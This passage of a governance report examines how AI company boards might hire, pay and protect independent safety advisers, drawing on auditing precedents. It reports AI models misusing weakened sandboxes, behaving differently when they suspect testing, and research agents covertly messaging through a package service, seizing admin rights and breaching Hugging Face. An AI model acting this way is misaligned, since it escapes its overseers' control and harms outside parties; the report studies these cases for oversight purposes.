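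A person should also recheck a random sample of what the AI reviewed. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that developers should then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Using Claude to search for Claude's own misconduct already hands a small part of that research to AI, though reading millions of transcripts by hand would be impractical.

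### The published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products, released on November 9, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for approved organisations. Directors should therefore ask whether each figure describes the underlying model or one of the products.

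Mythos 5.2 was tested in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose barriers Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The rate for Mythos 5, released in June, was 39%.

A drop that large is unlikely to be chance unless the test was very small, so the claim that Mythos 5.2 does this less often than Mythos 5 looks sound. But Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, scored 3.3%. Directors should see both comparisons, because Mythos 5.2's rate is a twelfth of Mythos 5's but about the same as Opus 5.5's.

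They should also see the counts behind the percentages. A rate of 3.1% could mean 1 scenario in 32 or 31 in 1,000. The 95% upper bound would be about 14% for the smaller test and about 4% for the larger.

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) summarises the result as a lower tendency to escape. Because the test weakened the sandbox's barriers, it mostly measures whether the model takes an opportunity to escape. Directors might misread the summary as meaning that the model is less able to break out of a sound sandbox. They also can't estimate the number of escapes in customer use by multiplying 3.1% by the number of tasks customers run, because most real tasks don't offer the same opportunity.

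Overall verdicts on a model's behaviour omit this kind of detail. Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5 described the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. That may have been a fair summary of many tests, but directors could not have inferred from it a 39% rate on one of them.

Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also looked for suspicion inside the model. Investigators examined transcripts from its behavioural audit using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to shape something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), citing the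 system card, reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

Directors can't tell what the overall rate of 3.1% implies for real use without knowing how often Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in the sandbox scenarios and how it behaved when it didn't. A rough worst-case calculation assumes that the model never uses outside resources when it suspects a test. The rate in the remaining scenarios would then be about 5% if the model had suspected a test in 43% of them all, and about 78% if it had suspected one in 96%. Neither result is an estimate of what the model does in real use, because the 43% and the 96%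 come from other tests and suspecting a test may not change the model's behavior.

Anthropic has published little about that, and cheema criticises the system card for estimating neither the direction nor the size of the effect. An adviser with access to the transcripts could at least separate the scenarios by level of suspicion and compare the rates. For now, a fair summary is that Mythos 5.2 misused a weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 and about as often as Opus 5.5, and that some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

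The biology results raise a question about thresholds. Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

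Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees that the model did not cross Anthropic's second biology threshold, but asks what number would have. An adviser should ask the same question before Anthropic tests its next model. The time saved has almost doubled while feasibility has stayed low, so someone could choose whichever measure suits the decision after seeing the results. The teams also reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, so the scores may understate what the model could do without those problems.

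### The Hugging Face incident, May to July 2026

OpenAI's account of how its models broke into Hugging Face gives dates for what staff noticed and decided, so we can ask where an adviser might have helped. OpenAI reconstructed much of what happened only later, so a fair test considers only what staff knew on each date and what an adviser could sensibly have asked at the time.

The trouble began during training on May 12, when an agent, a copy of a model working on a task, needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note for other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages. Others found the note and left their own, using the service as a message board. By May 26 some agents had also reached the internet from environments that were meant to block it.

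OpenAI says that around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and also noticed some cases of forbidden internet access. An adviser would probably not have heard about this, because large training runs produce many oddities and few of them matter. But a standing adviser might ask every month whether any model had reached something its environment should have blocked. In early June the accurate answer would have been yes, though the person answering would have known that only if the team had told them. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it did with the observation, and it is not public whether any director knew.

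On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. That advice was easier to defend then than it is now, because ExploitGym tasks involve hacking and signs of it were less surprising there. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the service on June 26, but staff appear to have found evidence of that only in July.

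An adviser who saw the June 27 record would have had an ordinary technical reason to question the test's validity, even without suspecting an attack. Agents that can exchange messages can share answers, so their attempts are no longer independent and their scores are hard to interpret. It is not public whether anyone on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) received this record.

The agents' heavy use of the service made it crash on July 4. The next day, staff found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. On July 6 they reported a flaw to the software's maker, and on July 7 cybersecurity evaluations resumed. The leaders responsible for the response still did not understand what the message board was or why it mattered, even though other staff had seen it in late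 May and again on June 27.

The restart was probably the best opportunity for an adviser, because somebody had to decide on it. The adviser could have asked what the agents had been trying to do, whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, what would stop them from doing it again, and whether the monitors that read models' reasoning were switched on. The monitors were off, and a board that heard this might have delayed the restart until they were on. But staff could truthfully have answered that they had closed every route they knew about, and reasonable directors might have accepted that. The agents later got out through weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI knew existed. It is also not public whether any director heard about the compromise before the restart.

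Agents reached the internet again on July 8, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff do not seem to have known. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in, and OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. An adviser who read the announcement would have had little reason to suspect OpenAI's models unless they also knew about the events of July 5. Even then, asking whether the two were connected would have been more a good guess than an obvious step. It is not known whether directors discussed the announcement that week.

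A new alert on July 19 led staff to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, connected the agents' activity to Hugging Face and told the company. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. By then the useful questions were whether the models involved were still running, what else they had reached and how staff had checked. Later events suggest that the answers needed checking. By July 23 staff had reported shutting down all work on the family of research models involved, but they later found another version, which they shut down on July 29.

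OpenAI says its teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation, but the public does not know when the committee first heard of the incident, or whether that was before July 21. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a committee that mostly reviewed releases may have had no scheduled occasion to discuss it.

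OpenAI has since concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. An adviser should check that claim like any other. OpenAI acknowledges that during its investigation it used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour, and a monitor tuned on an incident will tend to catch that incident. The adviser should ask how well the monitoring catches misconduct it was not tuned on, and how many false alarms it would have raised in the same week. If there had been hundreds a day, staff might have ignored the real one.

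OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A board adviser could check whether they do in an afternoon by asking for a list of those alerts, showing when each one occurred and when somebody paused the activity.

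## Paying the adviser and keeping the role independent

Reading failed attempts, searching logs and rerunning tests take a lot of skilled people's time. A committee has to decide how much of this work to buy and how to pay for it without giving the adviser a reason to be lenient with management.

### A sample annual budget

No AI developer appears to have published what it pays a board adviser, so the rates and sums below are assumptions. They are for a committee like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), with a standing adviser and four major releases a year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days, or three to four times a year.

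The lead adviser works two days a week for 48 weeks, plus ten extra days on each release. The security specialist works one day a week, plus the same ten days.

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lead adviser, machine learning | 136 days at $5,000 | $680,000 |
| Security specialist | 88 days at $5,000 | $440,000 |
| Engineer who runs tests and keeps records | Full-time, with overheads | $600,000 |
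| Biologists and other specialists on call | 40 days at $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Second expert who rechecks some findings | 30 days at $5,000 | $150,000 |
| The committee's own lawyers | 200 hours at $1,500 | $300,000 |
| Secure office, computers and vetting | Lump sum | $400,000 |
| Computing | Lump sum | $1,000,000 |
| Reserve for incidents | 20% of the above | $754,000 |
| **Total** | | **$4,524,000** |

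Computing is the least certain cost, because repeating a long test hundreds of times could make it several times higher. The developer could let the adviser use its models for free. AI companies already give METR access and tokens, the units of text by which they bill customers. But an executive who controls the free tokens can be slow to hand them out, so the committee should have enough money to buy computing at the normal price.

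A board that wants help only with Risk Reports could spend far less. Two people working 15 days on each of three reports a year would cost $450,000 at the same rates, excluding legal fees.

The UK AI Security Institute's budget provides a rough check on these figures. The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, so it spends less than £660,000 per technical employee. The sample budget pays for the equivalent of about 2.3 full-time experts at almost $2 million each, roughly twice as much. It assumes consultants' rates and spreads the cost of lawyers and a secure office over very few people. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, though for a much wider programme of research.

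A large developer can easily afford this budget. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to its share prospectus (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That is about $90 million a day, so the whole budget equals about 72 minutes of revenue, and a budget ten times larger would equal half a day's. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over those six months, but its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash.

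### Time and people are scarcer than money

Management will probably resist delays to a release more than the adviser's fees. If delaying a new model cost Anthropic 5% of its daily revenue, each day of delay would cost $4.5 million, as much as the adviser costs in a year. The 5% is invented, and some customers would buy later, but the comparison suggests that directors should spend freely on anything that shortens the final review. They could pay for a second evaluator to work alongside the first, or reserve computing capacity weeks in advance.

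The adviser can also do some of the work between releases. Gomez and colleagues compared kinds of internal audit and found that checking the model itself costs the most, needs the scarcest specialists and interferes most with releases. Checks on monitoring and access controls interfere less, and checks on who makes decisions interfere least. An adviser who does these other checks in quiet months can spend the last ten days on the model.

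Spending more money can't quickly increase the number of experts. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees by the end of September.

Suppose there are 300 such people, a third of them have tested recent frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and half of that third have no shares in a developer and no wish to work for one. That leaves 50 independent experts. If five developers each wanted three of them, their boards would take 15, almost a third. Many of the 15 would come from organisations that publish their findings, so better advice for directors would leave the public less informed.

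Part-time contracts reduce this loss, since a university or public evaluator can lend someone for a day a week. Committees can also train people from neighbouring fields, such as security engineers who have never tested a language model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left a developer could do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead. This is looser than the three-year rule suggested earlier for advisers, and seems acceptable only if the lead knows enough to check their work.

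### How an adviser loses independence

Adviser capture occurs when an adviser's judgement shifts in favour of those who control fees, access or future work. It can happen on the first day, if the adviser knows what the client hopes to hear, or so slowly that the adviser never notices.

Fees are the most obvious way an adviser's independence can be compromised, and having the directors pay instead of management solves only part of the problem. The directors may want good news too, particularly if they have already told investors to expect a new model. An adviser who hopes for another contract also has to think about other boards, because there are so few frontier developers that someone known for delaying launches could run out of clients.

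The need for access can influence even people who take no fee. METR relies on donations and can't accept any made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. This rule addresses financial influence, but METR still needs developers to give it access. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors who depend on good relations for access to future models may feel pressure to soften their reports.

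An adviser in a standing role becomes friends with the staff over time. After two years of sharing an office with the evaluation team, an adviser who calls a test worthless is criticising a friend's work. Moving the adviser's desk elsewhere would help a little, but the adviser would also hear less about the team's work.

A shared outlook is harder to detect because nobody has to apply pressure. An adviser who was taught by the same people as the developer's staff may share their view that automated tests are usually enough. Such an adviser could be honest, own no shares and still overlook what Model K's biologist saw.

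Finally, an adviser may hope to work for the developer later, perhaps in a job that comes with valuable shares. A candidate can pass every conflict check and still have this hope, which can affect the advice even if nobody mentions a job.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on paying inspectors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the results unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the readings.

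The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on 473 plants. In each of two regions, half the plants got a new system with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, fixed in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- a technical agency made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings;
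- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants in the new system then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

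Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. A safety committee can therefore choose its adviser carefully and still get bad advice if the payment terms are wrong.

Gujarat had already tried several familiar safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors whose reports were inaccurate. False reporting was still common, so while term limits and licences may do some good, they weren't enough there.

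Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped by itself. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

A second expert can check much of an adviser's report, such as how many trials staff ran, why the model failed those trials and whether a filter was on. But nobody can remeasure a model's risk the way a second team can remeasure a factory's pollution.

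The second expert should recheck a random fifth of the findings in every review. Rechecking a random fifth of the reviews would be weaker. If there were four releases a year and each release's review had a 20% chance of being rechecked, there would be a 41% chance (0.8^4) that the committee checked nothing all year.

### Pay consultants

Executive pay consultants do a job closer to a board adviser's. They advise directors on a matter in which the chief executive has a strong personal interest, and many have had a financial reason to please management. According to the University of Delaware, a US House committee found that at least 45% of Fortune 250 companies also bought other services from their pay advisers.

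Researchers have studied whether pay consultants' conflicts of interest raise chief executives' pay. Murphy and Sandino (2010), in *Executive pay and "independent" compensation consultants*, found higher pay in both the United States and Canada where the consultant sold the company other services. To their surprise, pay was also higher in US companies where the consultant worked for the board than where the consultant worked for management. Brian Cadman and colleagues, who studied large US companies at about the same time, found little sign that these conflicts raised pay.

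A different US study supports the opposite view on who should hire the consultant. *Remuneration consultants and CEO pay increases*, a summary by Guerdon Associates, which itself advises on pay, reports that median pay was 12.9% lower at companies where consultants worked only for the board than at similar companies where management had hired the consultants.

None of these studies assigned consultants at random, so the companies may have differed to begin with. A board that plans a large pay rise for its chief executive may hire its own consultant to defend it, which would make board-hired consultants look generous. A board already willing to stand up to its chief executive may also be more likely to hire its own, which would make board-hired consultants look strict.

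Murphy and Sandino's later paper, *Compensation Consultants and the Level, Composition, and Complexity of CEO Pay* (2020), found that companies with consultants paid their chief executives more, even after allowing for lasting differences between companies. The results suggest that conflicts of interest explain some of this gap, but that most of it came from the consultants' effect on what the pay packages contained and how complicated they were.

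The choice of comparison also matters. Board Agenda (2024) describes University of Southampton research which found that a chief executive's pay tends to rise when consultants compare it with pay at their own client companies. An adviser judging whether a model adds to the risk from rivals' models can similarly choose which rivals to use. Directors should ask who chose the rivals and what the answer would be with different ones.

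Together, the pay studies give modest support to banning advisers from selling other services to management. They don't show that having the board sign the contract is enough to make an adviser independent.

### The certificate at Brumadinho

The mining company Vale's Brumadinho dam collapsed on January 25, 2019, killing 270 people, or 272 in counts that include two unborn babies. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026).

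According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, documents seized by Brazilian prosecutors suggest that TÜV SÜD's own analysis had shown for about a year that the dam did not meet official requirements. The prosecutors allege that TÜV SÜD certified the dam anyway because it feared losing Vale as a client, and that senior people at both companies knew of the danger for months. Both companies deny this. The centre's account of the German investigation says the engineers used new, faulty calculation methods to declare the dam safe when they should have refused.

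In a separate US case, the SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated dam safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over 'False and Misleading' Claims* (2022) reported that Vale denied the allegations at the time. The case ended in March 2023 with Vale paying $55.9 million, according to NYU's database of securities cases.

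No court appears to have decided yet whether fear of losing Vale's business led the engineers to sign the certificate. The criminal trial in Brazil opened only in February 2026. A civil court in Munich has had a claim against TÜV SÜD since 2019 and plans to hear technical experts and witnesses, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, the claimants' law firm. Munich prosecutors expected to finish their investigation by early 2027.

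If the prosecutors are right, the certifier measured the problem correctly and then changed the method until the answer was acceptable. The case would then resemble Gujarat, with far worse consequences. A safety committee should therefore have the adviser settle both the question and the method in advance.

The case also shows a weakness in tests of financial dependence. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. TÜV SÜD is a large international group, so Vale might well have fallen below that threshold and still been extremely important to the local office that signed the certificate. Committees should ask how much the client matters to the people who do the work.

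### Which safeguards to adopt

The lead adviser in the sample budget would fail the 10% or 15% test, because 136 days is more than 60% of a normal working year. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the AI field may need a higher limit because it has so few clients. For a standing adviser, it is more realistic to accept the dependence and make the income secure. The committee should guarantee the whole fee for the whole term, whatever the adviser concludes.

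Evidence from Gujarat gives good support for **fees settled in advance**, since a fixed fee was part of the package that worked there. The fee has to cover the real cost of the work, or the adviser may be tempted to skip some of it. A flat fee also rewards an adviser for doing as little as possible, so the committee still needs rechecks. The committee should be wary of adding a bonus for accuracy. Accuracy was measurable in Gujarat, but a committee might end up paying for whichever facts are easiest to check.

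A fixed term protects an adviser from dismissal after one unwelcome report, but that protection can fail in the final year if the adviser hopes to be renewed. The committee could rule out an immediate second term and let the adviser return after a gap of a few years. That means losing someone useful when replacements are hard to find, and Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation can't be the main protection. Requiring a gap still seems worthwhile for the lead adviser, while specialists stay on to help the next lead.

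Banning the adviser from other work for management costs little, and the studies of pay consultants slightly support it. The ban should cover the adviser's firm and household, and any paid speaking or research. It has a real drawback in a small field, because it would exclude organisations that the company already pays to test its models. Those organisations can still brief the directors, but others should too.

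The committee should also try to bar the adviser from joining the developer for two years after the term ends. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that keep people from taking a job, so this restriction may not be enforceable there. At the least, the adviser should agree to tell the committee as soon as any talk of a job begins, and to stop work until the directors have decided what to do.

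**A shared pool of advisers** comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an administrator would assign advisers and pay them. At the sample budget's rates, advisers for five developers would cost about $23 million a year, just under a third of what METR raised in six months. Brundage and colleagues list similar ideas, including levies on the industry and payment by insurers or regulators, but say there is too little evidence to recommend one.

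Assigning advisers at random would be difficult because there are perhaps only a few dozen candidates, and many have ties to a developer. It would also stop directors from choosing their adviser, and they are more likely to confide in someone they chose. A reasonable compromise would be for the administrator to pick three eligible people at random and let the committee choose one. Gujarat had a regulator to run its pool, but an administrator who answered to the five developers could be captured just as an adviser can.

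**Approval by an outside body** is a weak safeguard if it covers only the appointment. Gujarat's regulator certified its auditors, and TÜV SÜD was well known. Anthropic's rule that its Trust must approve external reviewers may keep out an obviously unsuitable candidate, but the Trust can't know how a reviewer it approves will behave two years later. Requiring approval for dismissals would be more useful, because it would protect the adviser when management or the board most wants a change. The outside body would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether the adviser's work was poor or merely unwelcome.

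**Disclosure of dismissals** has only indirect evidence to support it. The study that Guerdon Associates summarises found that independent pay advisers were more likely to lose their positions where chief executives had received smaller pay rises. This suggests that clients punish unwelcome advice, but not that publicity would stop them. Still, disclosure takes little money or effort. The committee should announce within a few days that an adviser has left and why. The rule should also cover decisions not to renew, or the committee could avoid it by waiting for the adviser's term to end.

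A board adviser's report should also name the people who wrote it, even if only the directors read it. This is inexpensive, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

These measures mostly deal with money and jobs. The best protection against the influence of friendship and shared outlook is probably the second expert, if the committee picks somebody from a different background. A virologist, for example, might ask a naive question that the others stopped asking years ago.

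### Signs of capture that outsiders can see

Outsiders can't read the advice, and an adviser who agrees with every release may simply be right. They can still watch for warning signs:

- The company says it has an independent adviser but won't give a name, a term or the name of whoever signed the contract.
- The adviser's firm announces other work for the company, or the adviser appears in its advertising or at its launches.
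- The adviser joins the company or receives its shares soon after the term ends.
- The adviser leaves early, or the committee doesn't renew the contract, shortly after a delayed release or a public incident, and nobody explains why.
- The company loosens a threshold just before a model would have crossed it, and the adviser endorses the change without giving a technical reason.
- The adviser reports complete access after every release, while outside evaluators at the same company describe refusals and redactions.
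- The same adviser keeps the post for many years, and nobody ever rechecks the work.

Any one of these can have an innocent explanation, but several together should lead investors, journalists or an attorney general to ask the committee how it pays the adviser and who can end the contract. The strongest reassurance would be that the company delayed a release because the adviser objected, and that the adviser still held the post a year later.

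## Acting when the adviser and management disagree

An adviser who objects to a release may be wrong, and so may the executives who want it. Directors who can't judge the technical point themselves will be tempted to side with the person they know better, usually the chief executive. A written procedure, agreed before any dispute begins, gives them another basis for deciding. No AI developer appears to have published one.

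### One page for each dispute

The procedure should start when the adviser tells the committee's chair that a disagreement with management could change the directors' decision. Within one working day, management and the adviser together fill in a single page stating the fact they dispute, the evidence that would settle it, the consequences of waiting for that evidence, and what the company will do if time runs out. Smaller disagreements can go in the adviser's ordinary report.

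Stating the facts separately can be hard because many disputes also involve how much risk to accept. For example, whether search tools would help a beginner grow a pathogen is a factual question, and the adviser may know more about it than anyone else present. The directors should decide whether to accept a small chance of that happening. Neither the adviser nor the chief executive should make that decision for them by calling the model "safe" or "unsafe".

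The page should also name whoever can confirm each fact. In *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit, the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Sam Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This is one witness's account in a bitter lawsuit. If the page names the lawyer who gave such a clearance, a director can call that lawyer to confirm it.

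Each side should then write down a result that would change its mind. If management can't name a score that would make it delay, or the adviser can't name one that would make them drop the objection, more testing won't help and the directors might as well decide at once.

For the cost of waiting, management estimates the lost sales and any cost to safety, such as customers staying on an older model with weaker safeguards. The adviser describes the harm if management is wrong, and whether anyone could undo it. In money terms, a delay is worth its cost if

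p × H > C,

where C is the cost of the delay, H is the cost of the harm and p is the chance that waiting prevents it. If four days cost $20 million and the harm would cost $10 billion, the delay is worthwhile if p is above 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Nobody knows p that precisely, and the figure for the harm is a guess. But directors can often say whether they think the chance is nearer to 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000.

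If the adviser and management still disagree when a new model is due to launch, the launch should wait, because the company can release the model later but can't take back instructions the model has already given to customers. A security fix should normally go ahead despite the disagreement. Making launches wait lets an adviser block a release by working slowly, so the hold should lapse after ten working days unless the directors extend it or management caused the delay.

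Before voting, the directors should hear management and the adviser together, then the adviser alone. The minutes should record which account of the disputed fact the directors accepted and why, what would make them reopen the decision, and who dissented. The adviser should check that the minutes describe the advice correctly.

### The procedure applied to Model K

Suppose the adviser to Model K's directors learns on Tuesday evening about the rerun of the biology tests. By Wednesday afternoon, the two sides have filled in this page:

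| | Management | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed fact | With search tools, Model K would still score below the threshold of 80 | It would probably score 80 or more |
| Result of Monday's rerun that would change their mind | 84 or more | 76 or less |
| Cost of waiting, or of not waiting | About $20 million in sales | Possible help to someone making a pathogen, which nobody could undo |
| If there is no result by Thursday | Launch | Wait |

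The directors decide to wait. The rerun has 400 questions, which gives a margin of error of about four points, so they also agree that any score between 76 and 84 will count as crossing the threshold.

On Monday the model scores 81. Management says that the true figure could be below 80 and that the threshold was too cautious anyway. Both points may be right, but the directors already dealt with the first on Wednesday, and they can consider the second before the next model. They vote three to one to launch the model once the adviser has confirmed that detailed biology answers are blocked for everyone except vetted laboratories. The minutes record that the fourth director wanted to hold the model back entirely, along with the director's reasons.

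### What is known about OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) appears to be the only board committee at a frontier developer that has publicly confirmed delaying a model, and the confirmation came only through a trial. In November 2025, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said it could request a delay until the company had met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or change a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

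Kolter answered the question under oath on May 12, 2026, in the testimony about delays described earlier. Lopatto and Field (2026), posting live from the courtroom for The Verge, reported the two formal requests. Not For Private Gain cites pages 2169 and 2170 of the trial transcript for the two formal requests, the delays caused by requests for information, and the lack of pushback.

Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what it is given. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if Altman refused a request, because management accepted the requests Kolter described. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

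The delays caused by requests for information may be the more useful precedent. A director who isn't sure that a model is dangerous can still say that the file is incomplete, and management has to complete it before the review can continue. An adviser would make such requests more precise. Kolter has said that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. A handful of part-time directors can't easily guess which of that group's results are missing.

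The names of the two models and the directors' reasons are public, but OpenAI has not disclosed how long the delays lasted, what the company changed, or whether anyone outside management advised the committee. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the written consent that defines the committee's authority and the contract wording that defines "safety and security". Without these, outsiders can't tell which decisions need the committee's approval. For example, they don't know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

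Two later delays are public, but neither is known to be connected to the committee. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) attributes the decision to the requirements of the company's own Preparedness Framework. In September OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns its researchers raised. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

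Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond its task. Jackson credits OpenAI for what he calls a "seemingly unilateral" decision, but thinks a private company should not be the one to make it. Directors can take limited reassurance from the case, since management can stop a model on its own staff's advice, at least when it agrees with that advice.

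### The Post Office and Second Sight

The British Post Office shows what can happen when management does not agree. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of the state-owned company's branches, and they had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. From 1999 those accounts ran on Fujitsu's Horizon computer system, which sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

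In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired a small firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to examine its Horizon system. In its interim report in July 2013, the firm described two defects that had affected 76 branches, but said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The second finding was much more convenient for management, which went on defending Horizon as reliable.

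Second Sight then had trouble getting documents, including complete prosecution files, and the Post Office dismissed the firm in 2015. Confidentiality terms continued after its dismissal; the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Reports and statements* lists a June 2022 item about the Post Office, non-disclosure agreements and Second Sight. The firm's last report is now public on a journalist's website, under the title *Second Sight's final report*.

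Later in 2015 a new chairman, Tim Parker, asked the barrister Jonathan Swift to review how the Post Office had handled the complaints. Swift reported in February 2016 and recommended further work, including on whether Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely. The full board did not get his review. Parker told the public inquiry that he had restricted it on legal advice, to protect legal privilege, and accepted that he should have shared it. The Post Office then fought hundreds of subpostmasters in the High Court and lost in 2019.

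The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, found that senior and less senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*. In July 2013, for instance, a barrister warned the Post Office in writing that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had not told the courts about faults he knew of.

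The directors saw less, and several of them told the inquiry that they never received the barrister's warning. But they did know about Second Sight's interim report, and the minutes of their meeting that month show they worried it would expose the company to claims of wrongful prosecution. They could have asked how many convictions rested on Horizon data and who was rechecking them. It is not yet clear whether management misled the directors or the directors asked too little. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report covers the human impact and redress, and Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* describes another postponement of the rest in 2026.

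Second Sight was engaged by the company, not the board, and the company controlled its access and could end its work. Its experience is therefore weak evidence of how an adviser whom directors hire and protect would fare. The Swift review is a more troubling precedent for a board because it reached the chairman and went no further. An adviser's report should therefore go to every director on the committee at once, as the engagement agreement proposed earlier would require. The one-page procedure might also have helped in 2013 by leading the directors to ask whether Horizon had ever shown a shortfall that wasn't real. The absence of "system-wide" problems would not have answered that question.

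### When other people can overrule the directors

Good advice and a fair procedure are of limited use if someone else can replace the directors who rely on them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the whole board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have similar control of Alphabet. Directors at both companies can still object to a release, and a founder may not want the publicity of removing them. But an adviser may convince every director without convincing the founders, who have the final say.

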